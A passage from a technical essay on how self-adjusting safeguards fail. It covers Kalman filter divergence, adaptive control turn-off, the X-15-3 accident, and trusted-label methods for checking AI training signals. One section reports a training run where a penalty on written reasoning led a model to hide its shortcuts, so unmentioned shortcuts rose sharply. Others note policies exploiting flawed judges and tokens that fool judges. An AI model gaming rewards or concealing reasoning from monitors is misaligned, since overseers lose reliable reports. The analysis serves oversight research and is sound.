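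| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

A Q of 0.01 ends the true divergence but leaves an apparent one, since the estimate's error is three times what the filter calculates. A larger Q removes that too, but makes the estimate noisier when the target stands still. Q is therefore another fixed guess about error. Fitzgerald also showed that adding process noise doesn't always cure divergence. In the example, a filter with Q = 0.1 lags the target by 2.7 times the distance the target covers per step. If the target keeps accelerating, the lag keeps growing, and the designer has to add speed to the model.

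Another remedy is to check the filter's predictions against the measurements. Just before the 100th measurement, the filter predicts a position 5 meters behind the target. According to its own variances, the gap between prediction and measurement should have a standard deviation of about 1 meter, so a gap of 5 meters is clear evidence that the model is wrong. The plain filter computes this gap at every step but never uses it to set the gain. Adaptive versions estimate Q from the gaps, so the gain rises when the predictions are wrong.

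Prediction checks can also do harm. Many tracking systems discard measurements that are too far from the prediction, because a stray echo can look like a target. With a cutoff of three standard deviations, the filter in the example would be discarding more than half of its measurements by about the 60th measurement, and would soon lose the only data that could correct it. The check also misses a constant error in the sensor. If a radar reads 5 meters too far every time, the estimate settles 5 meters off and the gaps between measurement and prediction average zero, just as judges who share an error don't disagree.

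Divergence still occurred after these remedies were known. Daum and Fitzgerald (1983), in *Decoupled Kalman filters for phased array radar tracking*, drew on experience with several large radars built by the American company Raytheon. They traced two "rather common" types of divergence to ill-conditioning, meaning that small errors in the inputs or the arithmetic cause large errors in the result. "Rather common" is the judgment of specialists in these filters, not a failure rate.

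### Caution that stops learning

A diverging filter is too sure of itself. Wittenmark (1971), in *On the Turn Off Phenomenon in Adaptive Control*, studied a failure that comes from too much estimated uncertainty. Suppose a controller has to close a gap Δ between a measured output and its target. An action of size u changes the output by bu, but the controller has only an estimate b̂ of the effect b, with variance p. If the estimate were exact, the right action would be Δ/b̂. A cautious controller instead minimizes the expected squared error, which contains (Δ − b̂u)² + pu². The minimum is at

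u = (Δ/b̂) × b̂² / (b̂² + p).

The second factor is a weight between 0 and 1 that shrinks the action as uncertainty grows. With b̂ = 0.2, a variance of 0.04 halves the action, and a variance of 1 reduces it to less than 4% of its full size.

The trouble is that the controller can learn b only by acting. If the measurement noise has variance σ², one observation lowers the variance of the estimate by

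p²u² / (σ² + pu²).

With the cautious action, this reduction is always smaller than (b̂Δ/σ)². For b̂ = 0.2 and Δ = σ = 1, the limit is 0.04 per step. If changes in b add 0.05 to its variance at every step, the uncertainty grows faster than observations can reduce it as long as b̂ stays near 0.2. The action then shrinks toward zero, which effectively turns the controller off.

This agrees with the general rule in *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), course slides from DTU Compute at the Technical University of Denmark. According to the slides, turn-off usually occurs when b or the control signal is small, and cautious control suits systems whose parameters are constant or nearly constant, but not those whose parameters change over time. Constant parameters don't fully protect against turn-off, though. With b̂ = 0.01 in the example, removing one unit of variance would take more than 10,000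 steps. *Dual control and prevention of the turn-off phenomenon* (Mookerjee, Bar-Shalom and Molusis, 1985) studies a simplified model of helicopter vibration with unknown but constant parameters.

Caution is still a reasonable starting point. Sternby (1978) found in *Turn-off Reduction for the Cautious Regulator* that it seemed to work well in many cases, but called turn-off a serious drawback and simulated a simple way to reduce it. Dual control is a more general remedy that chooses actions partly for what they will reveal. *Adaptive dual control* (2002) describes adding to the controller's loss a term that depends on the quality of the parameter estimates, so a larger action can be worthwhile even if it slightly worsens the next output. In training, the equivalent would be to use some updates or labels to find out how good a doubtful signal is.

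Learned loss weights can get stuck in a similar way. A controller that has turned off may start learning again, because the limit on learning grows with the square of the gap Δ, which often widens when neglected. A weight that falls as the loss rises cannot recover this way. The work on turn-off consists of theory and simulations, so it shows how turn-off can happen, but not how often it has disabled a working machine.

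### How the X-15 set its own gain

The best-documented accident involving a self-adjusting controller is the loss of an X-15 in 1967. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber released at about 45,000 feet. It could fly at six times the speed of sound and climb above 350,000 feet, where the air is too thin for the tail surfaces to work, so small rocket thrusters steer instead. When the aircraft returns to dense air a minute or two later, a tail movement that had no effect at the top of the flight can turn it violently.

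The X-15-3 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that compared the rotation rate the pilot commanded with the rate the aircraft achieved. The gain determined how far the tail moved to correct each degree per second of difference. Pilots selected the gains on the other two X-15s, but the MH-96 adjusted its own. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then kept the oscillation below a preset size. This gave the fastest response that was still stable, and the designers didn't need to know the aerodynamics in advance.

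Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, write the quantity behind the adjustment as

y = |F(δ)| − k,

where δ is the controller's output, F is a filter that passes only frequencies at which instability was expected, and k is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain fell when y was positive and rose when it was negative. The controller therefore used the size of a small oscillation as its estimate of how close the aircraft was to instability.

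The adaptive controller flew 65 times, and NASA considered the X-15-3 superior to the other two X-15s for flights out of the atmosphere. During descent, the controller damped oscillations earlier than the fixed-gain system did. But its gain was too high or too low most of the time, usually without consequences.

Pilot commands, turbulence, electrical noise and structural vibration could all look like the beginning of instability, so the controller reduced the gain when it shouldn't have. Slack in the mechanical linkages blocked small oscillations, so the gain instead drifted too high until a larger disturbance caused brief shaking.

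The most dangerous error came from saturation. A large or rapid command could push the electronics to their limits, which masked the small oscillation that the gain depended on. The controller detected little oscillation, so it raised the gain past the critical value. The aircraft's motion then became unstable and grew until the tail surfaces were moving at their maximum rate, where the oscillation sustained itself. NASA reports two flights on which the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. This happened because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and the pitch correction was using all their available movement.

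Adaptation also concealed faults. Pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed in flight, and NASA lists "adaptive gain compensation" among the reasons. NASA presents this as a sign of reliability, which it is for one isolated fault. But if a system compensates for faults without reporting them, the pilot has no chance to notice that its spare capacity is shrinking.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

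Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft on November 15, 1967. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the events, which took less than five minutes:

- 10:30:07: The B-52 released the aircraft with all systems working normally.
- 10:31:07: Electrical arcing in the motor of a wingtip experiment began to disturb the aircraft's electrical system. It continued for nearly three minutes.
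- 10:31:28: Adams reported warning lights for the flight computer and instruments.
- 10:31:40: He began a planned rocking of the wings, exceeded the specified angles, and the nose started to drift to the right.
- 10:32:28: He reported losing the pitch and roll dampers.
- 10:33:05: He switched to direct control of the thrusters.
- 10:34:01: He reported a spin.
- 10:34:30: After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down in a 45-degree dive.
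- 10:34:37: The adaptive controller began to oscillate, driving the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second.
- 10:34:54: The aircraft started to break up.

The gain had been high because the tail had little effect in thin air. As the aircraft fell into denser air, the tail's effect increased rapidly, and the gain should have dropped just as fast. NASA had found that slack in the linkages delayed this drop during descents. Barshi and colleagues list a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. The system was thus controlling the aircraft in denser air using an estimate formed in thin air, much as a verifier's measured error rates become outdated when the policy changes.

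The measurement that left the gain too high may also have made it too low three minutes earlier in the flight. The controller used its gain to decide when to switch on the thrusters, and electrical noise could push the gain down. Barshi and colleagues report that the thrusters worked only intermittently during the wing-rocking maneuver, which fits this explanation.

### Dividing the blame

The original accident board concluded that Adams lost control because he was distracted, misread an instrument and possibly had vertigo. Its two major recommendations, to show the aircraft's heading in the control room and to screen pilots for vertigo, did not concern the adaptive controller. NASA's 1971 report gave the controller a larger role, saying that the loss of damping and effective control after the spin allowed the aircraft's motions to continue until they exceeded its structural limits.

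NASA reopened the X-15 accident case decades later to settle remaining questions about how the aircraft's systems had failed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) emphasizes how electrical, control and instrument failures combined and influenced the pilot's decisions.

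According to Barshi and colleagues, the arcing experiment started the accident, and managers had not required anyone to test that equipment under flight conditions. The aircraft was not designed to warn Adams of possible control problems and wrong data, and ground control did not warn him either. His main attitude instrument had two modes, and he apparently read one as the other. Barshi and colleagues think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Instead, a controller told Adams he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before Adams reported the spin.

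They also state that the oscillations induced by the adaptive controller produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Adams was supposed to disengage the system when he took direct control of the thrusters. The evidence indicates that he forgot, under an extremely high workload, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillations. The self-adjusting gain didn't start the chain of events, but it removed the last chance of recovery. Its off switch was of little use because an overloaded pilot had to remember to use it.

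Dydek and colleagues emphasized the controller's role more. They simulated the aircraft and the MH-96, and modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, spun and developed oscillations in its adaptive gain. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same failure. One of its improvements is to calculate how much of the tracking error comes from the tail surfaces reaching their limits (saturation), subtract that part, and adapt only to the rest.

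Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the program's roughly 200 flights would have been safe with the modern controller. Their simulation can't support so broad a claim, because they had no recorded data from the flight and chose the 80% loss themselves. The model also didn't reproduce Adams's excessive wing rocking or his recovery from the spin. The simulation shows that one assumed failure produces a similar crash, but not that this failure occurred. The modern controller would also not have tested the experiment's motor, corrected the instrument display or aborted the flight.

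One accident cannot show that adaptive control was riskier than fixed gains. The three aircraft made 199 flights, 65 of them with the adaptive system. If every flight had carried the same risk, the chance that a single fatal accident would happen on one of those 65 was still about one in three. The evidence against the controller is the recorded oscillations and the known ways its measurement failed.

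### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Case reports from AI developers are newer and much less detailed. In October 2026, Google published Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, together with a longer document, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

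- Features of solutions that are associated with shortcuts became 26% more common during training.
- Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the written reasoning.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If these figures describe the same set of shortcuts, there were about 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11 to about 46, while openly mentioned ones fell from 89 to about 80. A developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

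In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is the best evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, but it comes from comparing only two runs, and Google says the affected run was small and "not part of any production model".

The penalty taught the model to write less of what revealed a shortcut. This can also happen with a fixed penalty, and in Google's account, no estimate of the penalty's error determined its weight. The case is still relevant to self-adjusting training because it shows how quickly training can spoil a measurement that such a system might depend on. If a developer had used mentions of shortcuts as the measured cost for a Lagrange multiplier, the multiplier could have relaxed the penalty as mentions fell by 61%, even though shortcuts were increasing.

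The Google run is the closest of these cases to the training of commercial language models, but it involved neither a production model nor a self-adjusting weight, so it provides no direct evidence on how often such weights fail in production. A developer could also have such a failure without noticing it, because logs of weighted losses or estimated costs can look normal throughout. The X-15 investigators could reconstruct what happened because the aircraft transmitted its gains and control-surface movements to the ground, and radar independently measured its altitude and speed.

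## Evidence on outside checks: how much trusted data is needed

The X-15 investigators had radar data that no fault aboard the aircraft could distort. Trusted data provide a similar independent check on training, but they are expensive. The number of labels needed depends heavily on what they are for. A few hundred can measure a judge's average error, while guaranteeing a limit on harmful updates can take a hundred thousand.

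### A correction that works with any fixed weight

Prediction-powered inference estimates an average from a few human labels and many machine labels. Suppose people and a machine have both scored n answers, and the machine alone has scored N others. The estimate is

human average + λ × (machine average on the N answers − machine average on the n answers),

where λ is the weight on the machine's scores. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method, which gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the machine works. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added the adjustable weight; the original method corresponds to λ = 1.

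If both groups of answers come from the same source, the two machine averages have the same expected value. A machine that scores every answer one point too high adds one point to both averages, so the error cancels. The error cancels for any fixed λ, even a poorly chosen one, whereas plug-in shrinkage leaves part of the bias in the estimate.

A bad weight costs precision instead. With Y for the human score and f for the machine score, the variance of the estimate is

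Var(Y − λf)/n + λ²Var(f)/N.

Suppose people have rated 400 answers and a machine has rated a million others. Both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, their correlation is 0.7, and the machine's scores are one point too high on average. The last column shows the bias if the developer takes a weighted average of the two sets.

| Weight λ | Standard error | Bias with the correction | Bias of a weighted average |
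|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.071 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.077 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.241 | 0 | 3 |

The best weight is Cov(Y, f) / ((1 + n/N)Var(f)), which is about 0.7 here. With this weight, the 400 human ratings are as informative as 784 would be alone. If the correlation were below 0.5, a weight of 1 would do worse than ignoring the machine's ratings, so the weight needs tuning.

In the shrinkage problem, subtracting the estimated bias only gave back the trusted estimate. Subtracting the bias helps here because the machine has also scored the answers that people scored. If its scores for those 400 answers are lower on average than for the million others, the 400 were probably weaker than usual, and the formula raises the human average to compensate.

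The same correction works for a training loss. The developer adds λ times the difference between the machine-label loss on the N examples and the machine-label loss on the n examples. For any fixed model, the expected gradient is then the same as if people had labeled everything. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their results for convex losses, such as those in linear regression, and the losses of most neural networks aren't convex. A network that trains repeatedly on the same n examples can also memorize them, so its loss on them no longer represents its loss on new data.

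### Conditions for the correction

People have to label a random sample of the answers. Suppose a judge overrates short answers by 0.5 points and long ones by 2, and half of all answers are long. If people label only short answers, the correction with λ = 1 removes only 0.5 points of the 1.25-point average bias, leaving 0.75. As with shrinkage, the human labels also have to be correct.

The labels used to check a model must not be ones it trained on, because its errors on them would look too small. Developers who need the same labels for training and checking can use cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès (2023) describe in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*. The method rotates the labels so that each one is used to check a version of the model that did not train on it. This gave more precise results than reserving some labels for training only.

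Estimating λ from the same labels can also break the cancellation, because the weight then depends on chance variation in the sample. In the example, the difference between the two machine averages has a standard error of 0.1 points. A developer who tries λ = 0 and λ = 1 and reports the higher result will be 0.04 points too high on average, although each result is unbiased. The usual estimate of the best weight doesn't favor high results, so its bias is much smaller and shrinks faster than the standard error as labels accumulate. The guarantee for the tuned method therefore holds only in the limit of many labels. With a few dozen labels, a safer method is to estimate the weight on one half, apply it to the other, then swap the halves and average the results. This removes the bias but makes the weight noisier.

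### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

With unlimited machine labels, the best weight multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and machine scores. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can do better for right-or-wrong scores with randomly chosen labels. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. In that case, even unlimited machine labels can at most double the effective number of human labels.

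To see why, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge makes at least 100 mistakes. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Its approvals are always correct, but a flagged answer is as likely to be right as wrong. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge, so each human label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. In general, this best case multiplies the effective number of labels by twice the model's accuracy, which approaches two for a nearly perfect model.

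A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of trusted data needed. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a judge approves a random 90% of its answers. The judge will agree with correct human labels on 82% of answers on average, and its approval rate will be an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy, but its marks will contain no information about which answers are right.

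Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The factor stayed below two except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on their age.

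A better judge raises the limit. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one, as it is for formal proofs. Researchers have made use of this in training studies, and they have also tried choosing which answers to label instead of sampling at random.

### Proof checks on majority answers

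*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds an outside check to majority voting. A policy answers each mathematics problem eight times, and a separate system tries to prove the most common answer in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. If the proof succeeds, the answers that match the most common one receive a reward of 1.

If the proof fails, the method uses a fallback that doesn't reward the majority answer. Suppose five attempts give one answer, two give another and one gives a third. The fallback rewards for these answers are about −0.002, +0.108 and −0.204. After GRPO divides the rewards by their spread, the runner-up gets an advantage of +1.2 and the majority answer stays near zero. This keeps training from stalling, but the runner-up is also unproven.

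The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks after training on 7,500 problems.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Proof check with the fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Proof check, zero reward if it fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof check, majority reward if it fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |

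With the fallback, the proof check roughly matched true answers on all three models. The method in the last row rewards the majority whether or not the proof succeeds, so it gives the same rewards as plain voting. The gap of up to 7 points between the last two rows therefore probably comes from variation between runs or a difference in implementation, which makes the differences of 1 or 2 points elsewhere in the table hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues, however, read the last row as evidence that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse.

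The check is also fallible, even though it uses formal proofs. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 24% for a language model acting as judge. A language model first has to translate each problem into Lean, and a valid proof of a bad translation doesn't show that the answer is right. The method replaces human answers with a better verifier, but the answers it accepts still can't be fully trusted.

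### Choosing which problems to label

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, supplied true labels for 20% of the problems in majority-vote training. They first confirmed that wrong majority labels cause the collapse, since training stayed stable when they hid those labels from the policy. They then compared ways of choosing which problems to label.

Their selection score measures how much a true label would change the update. It is the distance between the list of GRPO advantages with the true label and the list with the majority label. Take the group with five, two and one matching answers:

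- If the majority is right, the distance is 0, so a label changes nothing.
- If none of the eight answers is right, it is 2.8. The label removes a bad update but can't reward anything.
- If the two runners-up are right, it is 5.3. The label reverses the reward for the wrong majority and gives a large one to the right minority.

Training avoided collapse with labels for the highest-scoring 20% of problems but still collapsed with labels for a random 20%, so the choice of problems matters a great deal. This doesn't show that 20% is enough in practice, because computing the score requires the true answer to every problem.

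The practical version, CARE, predicts the score with two small classifiers. The first estimates whether the majority answer is right, based on the policy's internal activations, the spread of its answers and their lengths. Where the majority answer seems most reliable, CARE trains on it, weighted by its estimated reliability. The second classifier selects which of the remaining problems should get a true label, and CARE drops the rest. With true labels for 20% of the problems, CARE did better than majority voting across several model families and closed much of the gap to full supervision.

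However, CARE requests labels only for problems that look unreliable, and the classifiers learn from those labels. If the policy becomes confident in a wrong answer and the first classifier marks it as reliable, no label will correct either of them. Reserving a few labels for a random sample of the problems marked as reliable would reveal such mistakes, though most of those labels would only confirm right answers.

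Even a weak outside signal can help if it is used only to adjust the weight of votes. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Liao and colleagues with a tool-based verifier whose accepted answers were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Giving accepted answers more weight beat plain majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding the rejected answers made results worse. Both results make sense if right answers are rare. For example, if 10% of all answers are right and 30% of accepted answers are, an accepted answer is three times as likely to be right as the average answer, but the rejected answers may still include most of the right ones.

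### A guarantee with a finite number of labels

Unlike these methods, a finite-sample certificate guarantees a limit on harmful updates, with a stated probability of being wrong. An update is harmful if it pushes the policy in the wrong direction, for example by rewarding a wrong answer. *Audit-First VAPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a certificate to decide whether to accept an update, send it to another verifier, or drop it.

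Let C be the coverage, the share of proposed updates that the system admits, and R the share of admitted updates that are harmful. To certify that R is at most ρ, the developer runs the system on n records with true labels and checks that

C(R − ρ) + √(log(3M/δ) / 2n) ≤ 0,

where M is the number of candidate rules and δ is the accepted probability of error. The square root is an allowance for bad luck in the sample. If no rule passes, the system admits nothing.

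On GSM8K, with a limit of ρ = 0.08, the results were as follows.

| Training | Harmful share of admitted updates | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update | 9.1% | 100% | 70.5% |
| Random selection | 9.6% | 41% | 69.8% |
| Certified selection | 7.0% | 41% | 74.1% |
| Second verifier on everything | 6.7% | 74% | 73.5% |

Certified selection reduced harmful updates from 9.1 to 2.9 per 100 proposals. Most of that drop came from admitting fewer updates, since a random cut to the same coverage would leave about 3.8. Certified selection also reduced useful updates from 91 to 38. Accuracy still rose, so either the dropped updates were worth little or the admitted ones were unusually informative. Using the second verifier on every proposal gave a similar risk with much higher coverage, but verification costs were 19% higher.

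The formula requires a lot of labeled data for a certificate. At a coverage of 0.4125 and a risk of 0.0697, the risk is only 0.0042 below the limit. With a single candidate rule and δ = 0.05, the allowance falls below that margin at about 113,000 labeled records. GSM8K has fewer than 9,000 problems, so the records would have to include many answers per problem. Afrin and Shihab's certificate, for a different quantity, needed a similar number of pairs. With 1,000 labels, a developer could not certify this limit at this coverage even if no admitted update were harmful.

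The guarantee covers the direction of the updates, not the safety of the final model. Hu and colleagues found that the limit failed in 3 of 60 runs with verifiers that made related mistakes.

### When training changes what the labels measured

Calibration guarantees usually require exchangeability, which means that swapping a calibration example with a future one would not change the probabilities. Training breaks this condition when it uses the calibrated result. For example, a developer might check 500 accepted answers and find that 25 of them, or 5%, are wrong because of one flaw in the verifier. Training then rewards all accepted answers, including the wrong ones. If the policy starts producing twice as many of those wrong answers and the same number of correct ones, 50 of every 525 accepted answers are wrong, or 9.5%. The 5% estimate was correct when the developer computed it, but it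 is now too low.

Freezing the rule and collecting fresh labels solve different parts of this problem. Hu and colleagues record what every candidate rule would do before they attach the true labels, so nobody can adjust a rule to suit the labels. The policy can still change, though, so the developer also has to freeze it while generating a batch of answers, then label a random part of the batch and train only on the rest. The labeled and unlabeled answers are exchangeable because they were split at random. Each update changes the policy, so the next batch needs new labels.

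Keeping the total probability of error at 5% over 100 stages limits each stage to 0.05%, which roughly doubles the labels per stage in the formula above. Labeling a fresh set at each stage increases the total far more, to about 210 times the labels needed for one certificate. In the experiments, renewal after every new set of answers gave 75.3% accuracy with 1.47 times the original amount of verification, and less frequent renewal gave 74.9% with 1.25 times.

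Reusing a certificate from one task on another can fail. When Hu and colleagues applied their GSM8K certificate to SVAMP, another set of arithmetic word problems, 10.7% of the updates it admitted were harmful, above the 8% limit. Recalibrating on SVAMP lowered the share to 7.4%.

### How fast a verifier can go out of date

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models check one another's answers without an answer key. The rejection rates given earlier come from this study, in which Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to spot. Strong models tended to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it.

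These rates don't come from a single training run, but they show how misleading an old measurement could become. Suppose a policy is right 80% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its right answers. Then 8% of the accepted answers would be wrong if the verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers, and 18% would be wrong if it rejected only 17%. A stronger verifier may not help much, since Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o had little advantage over a 7-billion-parameter model when the generator was strong.

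Detecting a change this large takes few wrong answers. Among 20, the verifier would reject about 14 at the old rate and 3 at the new one. Reliably detecting a fall in the rejection rate from 68% to 60% would take about 270. But finding even 20 wrong answers means checking about 100 answers if the policy is right 80% of the time, and 400 if it is right 95% of the time. The audit therefore needs more labels as the policy improves, which is also when the old measurement is least trustworthy.

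### Minimum weights, audits and alarms

Developers have cheaper options than a full certificate, but each covers a narrower range of failures.

| Measure | Cost | Can prevent or detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum weight | No labels; slower learning if the signal really is noisy | A safeguard that fades out | A safeguard with a wrong signal |
| Held-out audit | About 3/p labels to rule out a failure rate of p | Errors of any kind, including shared ones | Failures too rare for the sample |
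| Alarm | Little per check, plus false alarms | Changes in the number it tracks | Failures that leave that number normal |

The safeguard's minimum weight has to be set as a share of the total weight. Under learned loss weighting, a main loss of 0.01 gets a weight of 50, so a safety loss with a minimum weight of 0.5 would have only 1% of the combined weight. A proposed minimum share of 20% would prevent this, but nobody appears to have tested it.

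The nearest tested method limits a model's predictions instead of its loss weights. *Reference-Tail Trust* (Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, 2026) applies it to updates of graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as papers that cite each other. The updated network must give every possible answer at least e^(−H) times the probability the old network gave it. With H = 0.1, that is about 90%, and the loss on any one prediction can rise by at most 0.1. If the system can't confirm that the limit is met, it returns the old prediction. This guarantee needs no labels and holds however bad the update is, but it also limits how much the update can correct the old network's mistakes. Showing that an update improves predictions on average still requires labeled data from the same distribution as future use.

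Random audits can easily miss rare failures. If 300 random answers contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 labels. Targeted audits can find more flaws with fewer checks when the flaws are predictable. In Zhang's experiment with leaky test suites, repairing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of the wrongly rewarded programs.

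Alarms can run at every step, but one with a 1% false positive rate goes off about ten times in 1,000 normal checks. The evidence for them is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that an auditing agent flagged all six runs in which a policy exploited a flawed judge. In another test, language models that looked for reward hacking in code scored at most 0.4 out of 1 on exploits that changed a program's meaning. The survey also advises against treating entropy as a sign of healthy training.

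Repairs also go out of date. In one experiment in the survey, developers retrained a judge on the meaningless tokens that had fooled it. This prevented all eight of the collapses that false positives had caused, but a new search found other tokens that fooled the repaired judge 9% to 31% of the time. Of the remedies in the survey, periodic trusted rewards come closest to a general defense, but the evidence for them also comes from only one set of tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable mistakes at once.
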